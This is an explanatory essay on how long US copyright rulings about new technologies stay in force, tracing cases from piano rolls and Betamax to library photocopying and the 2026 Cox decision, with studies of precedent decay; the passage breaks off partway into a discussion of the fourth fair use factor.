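# How long court rulings on new technologies last, from photocopiers to AI

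## How a court ruling on one machine governs the next

Copyright in the United States comes entirely from federal statute, and Congress seldom rewrites the whole statute. It did so in 1909 and again in 1976. Since 1909, people have started photocopying journals, taping television programmes, swapping music files and training AI models on books, and copyright owners have sued over each. Judges had to apply the law to machines its drafters had never seen. Companies built businesses on the rulings, and lawyers cited them in disputes over later machines. Some writers on AI policy now hope that lawsuits can govern the most capable AI systems in the same way, so it matters how long such rulings last.

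### What the owner controls

Under *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, only the copyright owner may reproduce a work, prepare derivative works from it (such as a translation or film version), distribute copies to the public, perform the work publicly or display it publicly. Another exclusive right, which applies only to sound recordings, covers playing them to the public by digital audio transmission. Anyone else who does one of these things without permission infringes, unless an exception applies.

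A court must therefore decide which of these acts, if any, occurs when someone uses a new machine, and the answer can depend on how the machine works. *H.R. Rep. No. 94-1478*, the U.S. House of Representatives report on the 1976 Copyright Act, states that an image projected briefly on a screen or held momentarily in a computer's memory is too fleeting to count as a reproduction.

### Fair use

The broadest exception is fair use. English judges were already excusing "fair abridgements" in the eighteenth century, Justice Joseph Story summarised the approach for American courts in 1841, and the doctrine remained the work of judges until Congress put it into section 107 of the 1976 Act. Judges weigh four factors:

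1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or nonprofit and educational;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work, since some works (a popular song, for instance) lie closer than others to the core of what copyright protects;
3. the amount and importance of the portion taken, relative to the whole work;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

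Congress meant its fair use statute to restate what judges were already doing. The U.S. House of Representatives committee did not want to freeze the doctrine, "especially during a period of rapid technological change", and left courts free to adapt it case by case. That flexibility makes it harder for a ruling to last, because a finding of fair use concerns one party's particular use, judged on the evidence in that case, and the next party will bring different evidence.

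Leval (1990), a federal trial judge whose appeals court had disagreed with two of his fair use decisions, argued in *Toward a Fair Use Standard* that the factors gave judges too little guidance. He conceded that his own rulings had followed no consistent theory, and wrote that earlier decisions gave little basis for predicting later ones. He also warned against deciding cases by counting how many factors favor each side. He proposed that the first factor depend mainly on whether the use is transformative, meaning that it is productive and employs the material "in a different manner or for a different purpose from the original". Under this test, quotation that merely repackages the original will probably fail. Criticism, parody or quoting a passage to prove a fact can qualify, although a user with a transformative aim may still lose by taking too much.

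Law review articles don't bind courts, but four years later the Supreme Court adopted the article's idea in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had released a crude parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the publisher refused permission, and had sold nearly a quarter of a million copies before the publisher sued. An appeals court rejected the fair use defence because the song was commercial and borrowed too much. The justices unanimously reversed that decision. They defined a transformative work as one that adds something new, "with a further purpose or different character", and alters the original with new expression, meaning or message. They said a use can be fair without being transformative, but the more transformative it is, the less weight commerciality and the other factors carry.

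Defendants whose machines copy whole works mostly have to rely on the "purpose" half of that definition, because such copying rarely gives a work new meaning. The owner's derivative-work right covers any form in which the work may be "transformed," so the same word describes both what the owner controls and what others may do freely. Balganesh and Menell point out in *Going “Beyond” Mere Transformation* that the Supreme Court sidestepped this conflict in 1994. The Court returned to fair use in 2021 and 2023.

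### Infringing, and answering for someone else

The direct infringer is whoever makes the unlawful copy, but copyright owners often prefer to sue the company that supplied the machine, because the company is easier to find and has more money. The Copyright Act has no express rule for holding one party liable for another's infringement, so judges developed two, which the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes. Defendants are vicariously liable if they profit directly from the infringement and have the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if they do not know of the particular infringement. Courts have applied this rule to the owner of a venue where musicians gave infringing performances. Contributory infringement covers helping or encouraging someone else to infringe, and lower courts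 long found it wherever a defendant knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. In March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Supreme Court narrowed it to defendants who induce infringement or provide a service tailored to it.

Suing the maker of a machine is different from suing its users, and the maker can win even if some users infringe. Sony won such a case in 1984 over its Betamax video recorder. But when a company itself copies works to build its product, it is the direct infringer if that copying is unlawful, and its usual defense is fair use.

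### Which judges must follow which

*Cox* passed through all three levels of the federal courts. Music companies sued Cox, an internet provider, in 2018 in a district (trial) court in Virginia, where a jury awarded them $1 billion because Cox had kept serving subscribers it knew were repeat infringers. The regional appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, rejected vicarious liability, reasoning that Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did and so did not profit directly from infringement. It upheld the finding of contributory infringement, which the Supreme Court then reversed.

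How far a ruling binds other courts depends on which court issued it. A district judge's decision settles the dispute between the parties, and other judges may find it persuasive or ignore it. An appeals court's decision binds the district courts in its own region and later panels of the same court, but no other circuit. Circuit law can therefore differ by region, so the same machine can be legally safe in California and doubtful in New York. While the Fourth Circuit's ruling in Cox stood, it bound trial judges from Maryland to South Carolina but not those in other circuits. The Supreme Court's rulings on federal law bind every court in the country. The Supreme Court generally follows its own past decisions, but it does not have to follow circuit law, however settled.

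Sometimes the Supreme Court's justices split evenly, usually because one of them has stepped aside. The lower court's judgment then stands, but the tie sets no precedent. This happened in 1958 in a case about a television parody by the comedian Jack Benny. When parody came before the Court again in 1994, in the 2 Live Crew case, the Court noted that the earlier tie had produced no opinion and considered the question afresh.

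Later judges must follow a binding decision's holding, the part the court needed in order to decide the case. They may find its other remarks, called dicta, persuasive but need not follow them. Lawyers and judges sometimes get this wrong. In the 2 Live Crew case, the appeals court took one sentence from the Betamax opinion, about commercial uses being presumptively unfair, and treated it as a firm rule. The Supreme Court replied that the Betamax decision as a whole called for a balancing of interests and contained no such rule.

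A holding can lose its force in several ways. The court that made it, or a higher one, can overrule it by declaring in a later case that it was wrong. This differs from reversal, in which a higher court undoes the result in the same case, as happened to the Fourth Circuit in *Cox*. A later court can also distinguish the holding, which means it leaves the holding in place but declines to apply it because the facts differ. The Supreme Court distinguished the Betamax ruling in 2005, when it held a file-sharing company liable for encouraging its users to infringe. Congress can also replace a holding by statute, which in copyright requires only an ordinary Act.

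### The piano roll

By 1902 Americans had between 70,000 and 75,000 player pianos, and manufacturers were making at least a million perforated paper rolls a year for them. As a roll passed over a row of air ducts, each hole let in air that sounded a note. To make a roll, an arranger could work from the printed sheet music and mark where each hole should go. The White-Smith company owned the copyright in two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", and sued the Apollo company for selling rolls of them without permission.

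In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), the Supreme Court had to decide what "copying" meant in a statute older than the piano-roll industry. White-Smith argued that Congress had meant to protect the melody however it was reproduced. Apollo argued that the law protected only the tangible thing, the printed sheet. The justices sided with Apollo. They defined a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation", and most of the testimony was that even the people who made the rolls could not read them as music. The justices therefore treated a roll as part of a machine, not a copy. They said that if manufacturers were using songs without paying, that was a matter for Congress.

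The justices were themselves relying on rulings about earlier machines. A federal court in Massachusetts had decided in 1888 that piano rolls were not copies, and the loser's appeal to the Supreme Court failed because nobody printed the record. In 1901 an appeals court in the District of Columbia applied the same reasoning to the phonograph's wax cylinders, and an English court had also ruled for a maker of rolls. None of these decisions bound the justices, but they all reached similar conclusions. Congress had also amended the copyright law several times without overturning them, which the justices thought might well mean that it accepted them. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed reluctantly. He thought anything that mechanically reproduces a composition ought to count as a copy, and that Congress should change the statute if it was too narrow.

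The Court's holding could be read narrowly, to mean that these perforated rolls were not copies under the statute then in force, or broadly, to mean that nothing counts as a copy unless a person can read it. Lawyers call this the level of generality of a holding, and it can determine whether a ruling covers the next machine. The opinion mentioned phonograph records, but only to show how far White-Smith's theory would reach. No phonograph company was a party, so the remark was dictum. Still, *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908), in the trade paper *The Talking Machine World*, described the decision as of "great importance" to makers of records. That was a sensible reading, since the reasoning applied to a groove in wax at least as well as to a hole in paper. The justices did not decide whether a company selling rolls for public performance might be liable as a contributing infringer,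 because nobody in the case had complained of a public performance.

Congress responded within about a year, more out of concern about monopoly than about the meaning of "copy". In 1902 Aeolian, a large player-piano company, had signed contracts with many leading music publishers for whatever mechanical rights a court might recognise. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018), which draws on the surviving case files, reports that Aeolian had also agreed to pay for the litigation and, by its own account, had spent $50,000 on it. If White-Smith had won, Aeolian would have held the mechanical rights to much of the country's popular music.

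According to the House Committee on Patents' *The House Report 1 on the Copyright Act of 1909* (1909), more than 80 publishers were under such contracts. The committee first intended to give composers full control over mechanical reproduction, but the hearings persuaded it that this would probably create a "mechanical-music trust". It settled on a compulsory licence, which the owner cannot refuse and whose price is fixed by law. The U.S. Congress' *An Act To amend and consolidate the Acts respecting copyright* (1909) gave composers the right to control mechanical reproduction of their music, but once an owner had used a song that way or let anyone else do so, any manufacturer could do the same for two cents per roll or record. That licence still exists, though it has been much amended.

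Congress gave the new right only to music published and copyrighted after the Act took effect on July 1, 1909, so courts in New Jersey and Pennsylvania were still following the 1908 decision for an older work in 1914 and 1915. The decision's reasoning lasted far longer. Harry Henn, a Cornell law professor, wrote in a 1956 study for the Copyright Office that Congress had changed the result of the case "but not the underlying rationale" (printed in the Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Copyright Law Revision*, 1960). Composers now had a right over rolls and records, but nothing in the Act made a roll a copy. The idea that a copy is something people can read came up again in arguments over computer code, which programmers also punched on paper. The article *Music tells us of things we have not seen and shall not* notes the connection.

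Congress dropped the distinction in 1976. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* cover objects that hold a work by any method "now known or later developed", whether people perceive it directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". The U.S. House of Representatives committee blamed the 1908 case for "artificial and largely unjustifiable distinctions". The Act still calls objects that hold sounds "phonorecords" rather than "copies", which is probably a trace of the old distinction, but the owner's right of reproduction covers both.

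The Supreme Court never overruled *White-Smith*. Its practical effect lasted about sixteen months for new songs and years for older ones, and its reasoning survived until 1976. A phonograph maker who read the decision in 1908 could not have predicted any of this from the text. Companies that have since relied on rulings about photocopiers, video recorders or search engines have been equally unable to predict how long those rulings would last.

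## What it means for a holding to survive

A holding's validity, reach and practical effect can each end separately, so it isn't enough to check whether a court has overruled it. For example, no court had overruled *White-Smith* by 1980, but a lawyer who cited it that year to argue that a computer disk cannot be a copy would have lost under the 1976 Act.

A holding is valid until a court with authority over the question overrules it or Congress replaces it. It reaches a successor technology, a later machine or service that does much the same job, if courts apply it there too. It has practical effect as long as people would act differently without it, for example if a company sells a product it would otherwise withdraw or pays for a licence it would otherwise skip.

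Validity is the easiest of these to look up, but even that can be unclear. In *Cox*, the Supreme Court reversed a judgment that rested on a 2018 Fourth Circuit decision. Other circuits had long used a similar test of knowledge plus material contribution. The copyright professor Tyler Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), wrote that the majority "seemingly" rejected that test. Lawyers must now work out which of the older decisions are still valid.

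### Holdings that last in one sense only

Suppose the Supreme Court had held in 1950 that people may record radio concerts at home on a wire recorder, a machine that stored sound on thin steel wire. If no court had overruled the decision and Congress had left it alone, it would still be valid today, but it would affect almost no one because hardly anyone owns a wire recorder.

A holding can also keep affecting people after it is overruled. Suppose a court rules that jukebox owners must pay publishers for every song, the owners sign twenty-year contracts to do so, and a year later the court overrules itself. The owners go on paying under those contracts for another nineteen years.

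Something close to the wire recorder case has happened to a statute. In 1998 Congress gave internet providers a "safe harbor" from liability for their users' infringement if they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a provider is not liable merely for serving customers it knows to be infringing. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed that Cox should win but rejected the majority's reasoning, wrote that this "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". Cox's lawyer had conceded at argument that the provision would do nothing under such a rule. The majority answered that the provision only creates defences and never made anyone liable. The safe harbor is still valid law, but providers now have little reason to meet its conditions.

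A holding can also remain valid without covering a newer technology. Suppose an appeals court holds that shops may rent out films on cassette, because renting passes on the same object without copying it. Shops then start renting films over the internet, where every rental puts a new copy on the customer's device, and the court declines to apply its earlier decision. Shops can still rely on the holding to rent out cassettes, but not downloads.

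A court's reasoning sometimes outlasts the decision it appeared in. In 1912 the U.S. Supreme Court decided a patent dispute about ink for the mimeograph, an office duplicating machine, and in 1917 it overruled that decision. The Court still quoted the 1912 opinion in the Betamax case, *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), for its remark that holding sellers liable for goods that also have lawful uses would "block the wheels of commerce." The *Cox* majority cited it too, for a different point. Both opinions could cite it because the 1917 decision had rejected the mimeograph ruling on other grounds. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular proposition is still valid than whether a case is.

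A ruling could extend to a new technology without having any practical effect. For example, courts might apply a ruling on home taping to recorders that keep programmes on remote servers. This would change nothing in practice if every company offering such a recorder already had licences from the studios and would keep paying for them regardless.

A holding can also shape what people do with a machine that no court has considered. *Legal Precedent* (Landes and Posner, 1976) coined the word "superprecedent" for a decision that defines the law so effectively that disputes never arise or settle early, and appeals courts may never cite it. The Internet Law Treatise's *Sony Corp. of Am. v. Universal City Studios, Inc*, hosted by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, credits the Betamax ruling with this kind of effect, saying it left companies free to sell photocopiers, personal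 computers, routers, CD burners and iPods without fear of copyright owners. This is an advocate's account, and nobody can observe what those companies would have done had Sony lost. Photocopier makers had been selling their machines for decades before the 1984 ruling, so it cannot be the whole explanation for them.

### One decision at three levels

Sony won the Betamax case by five votes to four. Most owners used the recorder for time-shifting, which means taping a broadcast to watch it later. Whether the Court's holding has survived depends on how one states it.

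Stated narrowly, the holding in Sony v. Universal is that Sony may sell the Betamax to the public. No court has overruled that, but nobody needs it, because Sony stopped making the machine long ago. Read this way, the holding is like the one about the wire recorder.

At a middle level of generality, the Betamax holding is that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". This is the staple article rule, which the Court took from patent law. It is still good law, since all nine justices accepted it in *Cox* and the majority relied on it. But the Court could have distinguished Betamax instead of extending the rule from a recorder to an internet connection. The 1984 opinion stressed that Sony's only contact with Betamax owners was at the moment of sale, and noted that lower courts had found contributory infringement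 where the relationship was ongoing. Cox had an ongoing relationship with about six million subscribers, and it received 163,148 notices of infringement in roughly two years.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes arguing from precedent, where judges follow an earlier decision because the two cases are the same, from arguing from analogy, where they follow it because the cases are similar. The *Cox* majority treated selling a machine and supplying a service as the same for this purpose, and said little about the difference.

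Stated broadly, the principle of Betamax is that Congress should decide how copyright responds to new technology. The opinion refers to "consistent deference to Congress when major technological innovations alter the market", with *White-Smith* among its examples. It is much harder to tell whether this principle has survived. When the justices ruled against the file-sharing company in 2005, they did not wait for Congress to act. In 2026 the majority wrote that it was "loath" to expand liability beyond its existing precedents, which sounds like the 1984 attitude. Sotomayor instead took Betamax to mean that courts should settle the scope of liability by looking at how other areas of law treat people who help wrongdoers. On that reading, Betamax only barred courts from inferring a seller's intent from the nature of the product, and left judges free to recognise other grounds for liability.

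Nothing in the doctrine of precedent settles which level is right. Landes and Posner define a holding as the minimum rule needed to explain the outcome, whether or not the judges wrote it down, and they expect the rule from any single decision to be extremely narrow. Courts are less consistent. According to the law review article *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, the Supreme Court has in recent years treated a case's holding as any of the following:

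- the proposition that this outcome follows from these facts
- the main rationale for the outcome
- any condition without which the outcome would have been different
- any proposition on the court's analytical route to the outcome

Whether the Court in Betamax held that time-shifting, or taping a programme to watch later, is fair use depends on the definition of a holding. The justices gave two reasons for counting time-shifting as a lawful use. Many copyright owners did not object to it, and it was fair use even where they did. Either reason would have been enough to protect Sony. If a holding must be necessary to the outcome, neither reason qualifies, and the Court never strictly held that time-shifting is fair use. The Court did hold this if a holding includes any reasoning that led to the outcome.

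### Specific, neutral and deliberately narrow

A technology-specific holding depends on how a particular machine works. *White-Smith* is an example, because the justices relied on the fact that people could not read the holes in a piano roll. Landes and Posner predicted that such holdings would lose value fastest. For example, they expected judges to stop citing a decision that required railroads to station flagmen at certain crossings sooner than one that set out a broad principle of liability for accidents. They compared the narrow decision to a machine built for a single industrial task and the broad one to an adaptable machine.

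The staple article rule, by contrast, is technology-neutral. The same test applies to a video recorder, a photocopier or an internet connection, so the rule doesn't become obsolete when one of them does. But it settles less, since a company can be certain that the rule is good law and still not know whether its new machine passes. Landes and Posner thought superprecedents would be rare because a highly specific decision controls only the few cases with nearly identical facts, while a highly general one seldom gives an answer clear enough to prevent a dispute.

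Judges also leave questions open on purpose, whether or not their reasoning depends on a machine. The Betamax trial concerned private home recording of free broadcasts. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that nobody had raised the swapping of tapes, the playing of tapes in public, or the recording of cable and pay television. The justices also declined to say how much lawful use a product needs, because time-shifting was enough on any view. Since they never decided whether the holding covers the taping of pay television, a later court's refusal to apply it there should not count as a failure to survive.

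### What citation counts measure

Researchers have tried to measure how precedents age by counting how often judges cite old decisions. Counting citations is much easier than working out whether anyone's conduct still depends on those decisions.

Landes and Posner began this line of work by borrowing from the economics of investment. They treated the body of past decisions as a stock of capital, like a factory's machines, which supplies information about what the law requires. If *L* is the stock, *I* the year's new decisions and δ (delta) the fraction that loses its value each year, then

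*L*(this year) = *I*(last year) + (1 − δ) × *L*(last year).

A precedent becomes less useful when circumstances change, as a ruling about a collision between two horse-drawn wagons did once people drove cars.

To estimate δ, they recorded the age of every decision cited in 658 federal appeals court opinions from 1974 and 1975, with smaller samples from the appeals courts in 1960 and the Supreme Court's 1974 term. In the main sample, the median age was 9.8 years for citations to Supreme Court decisions and 4.3 years for citations to other courts' decisions. The averages were higher, about 19 and 10 years, because a few very old cases pull them up. Patent, copyright and trademark opinions cited older Supreme Court decisions than most, with an average age of about 31 years, but that average comes from only 46 citations.

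Converting the ages of cited cases into a rate of decay requires accounting for growth in the number of decisions. If courts publish more every year, the pool of available cases gets younger, and judges will cite recent ones more often even if the old ones are as good as ever. Suppose the average citation is ten years old. If the number of decisions published each year is constant, that average implies that precedent loses 10 per cent of its value a year. If the number grows by 5 per cent a year, the same average implies a loss of only 5.5 per cent.

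*The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (Black and Spriggs, 2013) measured how often courts cite Supreme Court decisions as the decisions age. Between a decision's first and twentieth year, citations fell by about 81 per cent in the Supreme Court and by about 85 per cent in the appeals courts. Lee Epstein, who reviewed the study for the online journal Jotwell in 2014, explained that it covered all 6,299 decisions from the 1946 to 2004 terms. Epstein was struck by how little besides age mattered. Citations to rulings on statutes fell at nearly the same rate as citations to rulings on the Constitution, and it made almost no difference whether the sitting justices were ideologically close to those who had decided the case. Citations fell more slowly for decisions that the Court had often interpreted, but that advantage tended to vanish after a decade or so.

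Chang and Miller (2024), in *Decay of Precedents in State Supreme Courts*, found an even more regular pattern in the highest courts of 48 states. They examined about 115,000 citations that these courts made in 2003 and about 103,000 from 2019, and traced the courts' 2003 opinions through some 260,000 later citations. Among the citations made in 2003 and 2019, the number fell by a roughly constant proportion with each additional year of the cited decision's age. The decline stayed smooth when they split the data by court, type of case or how closely the citing judge had discussed the decision. About 10 per cent of the 2003 opinions were never cited, and one that had gone seven years without a citation was unlikely ever to get one.

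The smooth curve is some evidence against the idea that new inventions make rulings obsolete, since that should produce bumps. Chang and Miller concluded that changing social or economic conditions do not seem to drive the decay. But their data pool every kind of dispute, from murder to wills. A sudden collapse in the value of a few copyright rulings would not show up in such a large total, so the study can't show whether new machines shorten the lives of rulings about old ones. Together with Black and Spriggs, it does provide a baseline. Citations to a decision ordinarily fall steeply over twenty years, even when the decision has nothing to do with technology.

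A decision can keep its authority even as citations to it fall. A superprecedent gets few citations because it settles the law so clearly that few disputes over it reach court. Judges also tend to cite the latest restatement of a rule. In *Cox*, the majority took its wording of the staple article test from a 2005 concurring opinion that quoted *Betamax*, and a judge applying the test in 2030 can cite *Cox* instead. Citations to *Betamax* could then dwindle while courts went on applying its rule.

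Citation counts also overstate how well holdings survive, because judges often cite decisions they don't intend to follow. Hitt (2016), in *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy*, used Shepard's Citations, an index that classifies how each later opinion treats an earlier one, for example by following, distinguishing, criticizing, limiting or overruling it. He compared how often judges at all three federal levels followed each Supreme Court precedent from 1946 to 2010 with how often the justices cited it. The ten most cited decisions and the ten most followed had no case in common. The most cited include landmarks such as *Gideon v. Wainwright*, on the right to a lawyer, while the most followed is *Slack v. McDaniel*, on when prisoners may appeal. Decisions in which a majority of the justices had rejected every possible rationale for the result drew more Supreme Court citations than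 others, but lower courts followed them less. Earlier researchers who counted all citations alike had found that precedents the Court later overruled looked especially authoritative.

### What to record about each ruling

Tracking whether a holding survives requires following it individually, not just counting its citations. Comparing rulings on different machines requires the same facts about each ruling: the year, the court, the holding stated narrowly, the successor technology, the number of years until the first serious test, and the outcome. A test is serious if a court or Congress had to settle whether the holding covered the successor and the answer made a difference, so a passing citation doesn't count.

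| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Extended | A later court applied the holding to the successor technology. |
| Distinguished | A later court left the holding in place but declined to apply it, because the facts differed. |
| Narrowed | A later court kept the holding but reduced the range of cases it covers. |
| Replaced by statute | Congress enacted a different rule. |
| Overruled | The same court or a higher one declared the holding wrong. |
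| Outlived | The holding is still valid, but the machine or practice it concerned has disappeared. |

The entry for *White-Smith* would record a 1908 Supreme Court holding that perforated piano rolls were not copies under the statute then in force. It would list the phonograph record as the successor and "replaced by statute" as the outcome, with the first serious test coming about a year later, when Congress wrote the 1909 Act. It would not show that the Court's reasoning survived until 1976. Stating holdings narrowly will make rulings look shorter-lived than stating them broadly would, but broad statements are worse, because almost any decision survives at a high enough level of generality. The remedy is to note separately any broader rule that courts went on using.

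One holding can have several outcomes, so each outcome needs its own date and successor technology. The Supreme Court, for example, distinguished Betamax in 2005 and extended it in 2026. A 2025 decision counts as "untested" rather than as having survived if no court has yet had to apply it to a newer technology.

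## Photocopiers, library copying and the 1976 statute

American libraries were photographing pages for readers by the early twentieth century, but the process was slow and expensive. One judge remembered it costing about two dollars a page in the 1930s. Office copiers made copying quick and cheap from about 1960. Williams & Wilkins, a family-owned medical publisher in Baltimore, decided that libraries should pay for what they copied from its journals, and its suit against the federal government led to the first court ruling on library photocopying.

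### Two libraries in Bethesda

*Williams & Wilkins Company v. The United States*, decided by the Court of Claims in 1973, concerned eight articles from four journals, each with about 3,100 to 7,000 subscribers. According to the court's findings, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research organisation, bought two subscriptions to each journal for a staff of more than 12,000. Its library photocopied articles for any researcher who asked. In 1970, four employees filled 85,744 requests, copying about 930,000 pages. The library spent $86,000 on photocopying that year and about $85,000 on journals.

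The National Library of Medicine, on the same campus in Bethesda, Maryland, also sent free photocopies to libraries across the country that asked to borrow journal articles, and the libraries could keep them. It sent about 120,000 of these in 1968. Private organisations, particularly drug companies, made about 12 per cent of the requests.

Both libraries normally limited each request to one copy of one article per journal issue, up to about 50 pages. The National Library of Medicine also turned away most outside requests for recent articles in 104 widely held journals. But ten colleagues could each request the same article.

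Williams & Wilkins wanted two cents a page for photocopies of its journals. In 1967 the National Library of Medicine stopped copying them for a month, then resumed and kept count for about 90 days. At that rate it would have owed $250 to $300, which its director called a "surprisingly small sum". The library did not pay, and on 27 February 1968 the publisher sued in the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the United States. Congress had allowed copyright suits against the government in 1960, but only for compensation, so the judges could not have ordered the libraries to stop copying.

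### Thumbs up or thumbs down

The trial judge, James F. Davis, found the government liable. In 1973 the full court disagreed by four votes to three.

Like the justices in *White-Smith*, the judges had to decide what "copy" meant in an old statute. The 1909 Act gave owners the exclusive right to "print, reprint, publish, copy, and vend" their works. Earlier statutes had used "copy" for pictures and "print" for books, and the majority doubted that Congress had meant to drop this distinction. It also relied on the rules of the Library of Congress, whose head had been a leading sponsor of the Act. Those rules had let readers photograph "articles bearing claim of copyright" both before and after 1909. In dissent, Chief Judge Wilson Cowen could find no decision since 1909 that read "copy" so narrowly, and Judge Philip Nichols suspected that the "articles" in the Library's rules were objects on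 display.

The majority then listed eight considerations that favoured the libraries on fair use, among them their nonprofit purpose, similar exceptions in foreign law and long custom. Libraries had copied openly for decades, and in 1935 a book publishers' association had agreed to tolerate single copies for scholars. The court therefore had to ask whether faster machines could make an accepted practice unfair. The trial judge thought they could, because the association had made that agreement when copying was too cumbersome to threaten sales. The majority thought the libraries' limits on copying mattered more than the number of copies.

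Their decision rested mainly on the balance of harm. Everyone agreed that medical research would suffer if the copying stopped, but the publisher had not proved that it was losing money. Subscriptions to *Medicine*, one of the four journals, had risen from about 2,800 in 1959 to 5,400 in 1969. The publisher had never studied the effect of photocopying, and its chairman relied instead on "general business common sense".

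Nichols thought the majority had asked the wrong question, because the publisher wanted royalties and did not want to stop the copying. The majority answered that a finding of infringement would also apply to private libraries, which courts could order to stop copying, and that no court could make a publisher sell licences. Congress had dealt with piano rolls in 1909 by writing a compulsory licence, but the judges believed they had no such power and could only give a "thumb's up or thumb's down". So they gave the benefit of the doubt "to science and the libraries" until Congress acted more specifically. They cited *White-Smith* as an example of judges leaving such a choice to Congress, and hoped their own ruling would be only a "holding operation".

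The majority also limited its ruling to these two libraries' practices on this evidence, and declined to address computer print-outs or other new technology. Nichols predicted that libraries would nonetheless take the ruling to mean that copyright owners had no rights against them. He called it "the Dred Scott decision of copyright law", after the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens.

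The Supreme Court heard *The Williams & Wilkins Company v. The United States* in December 1974. According to the transcript, the publisher's lawyer, Alan Latman, said the publisher had offered libraries a licence averaging about $3.65 a year per journal. If half the subscribers to *Medicine* were libraries and all of them paid, the licence would bring in about $10,000 a year, for a journal with gross revenue of perhaps $50,000. Latman said the publisher withdrew the offer after the National Library of Medicine threatened to cancel its subscriptions and private libraries indicated they would follow.

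In February 1975 the Supreme Court split four to four in *Williams & Wilkins Co v. United States*, with Harry Blackmun taking no part, and affirmed the judgment in a one-sentence opinion. As with the Jack Benny case, the tie set no precedent, so the 1973 ruling bound only the Court of Claims.

### Congress writes the rules

Congress passed a new copyright statute in 1976, after years of work. Moss (1999), in the Justice Department memorandum *Whether Government Reproduction of Copyrighted Materials Invariably is a "Fair Use"*, identified three steps that Congress took on photocopying. Congress gave owners the right to reproduce a work "in copies", which ended the doubt about the old word "copy". It also named copying for teaching, scholarship and research among the uses that can be fair, and added an exemption for libraries in section 108.

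Section 108 lets a library make a single copy of a journal article for a reader, provided the library is not seeking commercial advantage. The copy must become the reader's property, and the library must have no notice that the reader wants it for anything except private study, scholarship or research. The exemption does not cover "systematic" copying. Libraries may still supply one another with copies, provided the receiving library does not take so many that they replace a subscription.

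Congress did not say how many copies a library could obtain from other libraries before the copying substituted for a subscription. A national commission on new technology worked out guidelines with libraries, publishers and authors, and Congress printed them in its final report on the bill. They allow a library to obtain up to five copies a year of articles that a journal published in the previous five years. Beyond that, the library should subscribe or get permission. The guidelines are not law, but they gave librarians a specific number, which the 1973 judges could not have done. Groups representing authors, publishers and teachers negotiated separate guidelines for classroom copying, which a House committee endorsed as a reasonable reading of the minimum that fair use allows.

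Publishers still needed a way to sell permission to copy. In 1977 the Copyright Clearance Center, a nonprofit, opened as an agent for publishers who chose to join, although the 1973 majority had doubted that a satisfactory licensing scheme could exist without legislation. A user could pay for individual copies or buy an annual licence covering everything registered with the center. The center based the annual price on the number of employees and a survey of what they copied, and shared the money among the publishers.

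Lawyers disagreed about whether section 108 had superseded the 1973 ruling. Counsel for the Copyright Clearance Center argued that Congress had shown its disapproval by giving this kind of copying its own exemption, with conditions that the two Bethesda libraries could not have met. Moss replied that section 108 forbids nothing. It is a safe harbour, a list of things a library can do without worrying about fair use, and its text preserves whatever fair use allows. Patry (1995), a law professor who had represented publishers early in the Texaco litigation described below, wrote that the 1976 Act addressed photocopying but did not settle the issue.

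Moss's reading fits the words of the statute better, but librarians with an exemption and a numerical guideline had little reason to rely on a disputed fair use ruling. Section 108 became the rule librarians followed for paper copies, though it ran into problems once libraries went digital.

### The same machine in other hands

Section 108 did not protect commercial copying businesses. In 1991 Constance Baker Motley, a federal judge in New York, ruled against the copyshop chain Kinko's for selling coursepacks (bound sets of readings chosen by a professor) without the publishers' permission. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), many copyshops then began asking for permission for the first time.

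Texaco's practice was much closer to NIH's. In *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc*, 83 publishers sued the oil company because its four to five hundred researchers photocopied journal articles, many of them to keep on file. Judge Pierre Leval, whose 1990 article had proposed the transformative use test, ruled against Texaco at trial in 1992. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, affirmed in 1994. Texaco was a business that could have bought a licence from the Copyright Clearance Center, and its scientists' copies did the same job as the originals. The appeals judges, quoting Leval, said that copying which was reasonable in 1973 had "ceased to be 'reasonable'" once licences were available. The parties settled in May 1995, according to Stanford's *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc*, a collection of documents from the case, so the Supreme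 Court never ruled on it.

James Smith, who owned a copyshop in Ann Arbor, Michigan, read up on fair use in a law library and decided that the Kinko's ruling was wrong. He advertised that professors who used his shop need not wait for permission. Three publishers sued him over six excerpts of 17 to 95 pages, which made up 5 to 30 per cent of the books. A panel of three judges sided with Smith. The full Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, reheard the case in 1996 and ruled against him by eight votes to five, though it found that he had not infringed wilfully. The majority dismissed the relevance of the 1973 ruling in one sentence, saying that there had been no licensing market then.

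For federal agencies, however, the 1973 ruling still mattered, because as of 1999 it was binding in every copyright suit against the United States. All such suits go to one trial court, whose decisions can be appealed only to the Federal Circuit, and the Federal Circuit treats the old Court of Claims decisions as its own. In the late 1990s the Copyright Clearance Center was trying to sell licences to agencies, and the Commerce Department asked the Justice Department whether the government ever needed one. Moss answered that it sometimes did, but warned agencies not to pay for copying that was already fair, because a habit of paying might later count against them.

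### The circularity argument

That warning comes from a puzzle about the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for the work. The argument goes like this:

1. A court counts harm to the owner's market against the user.
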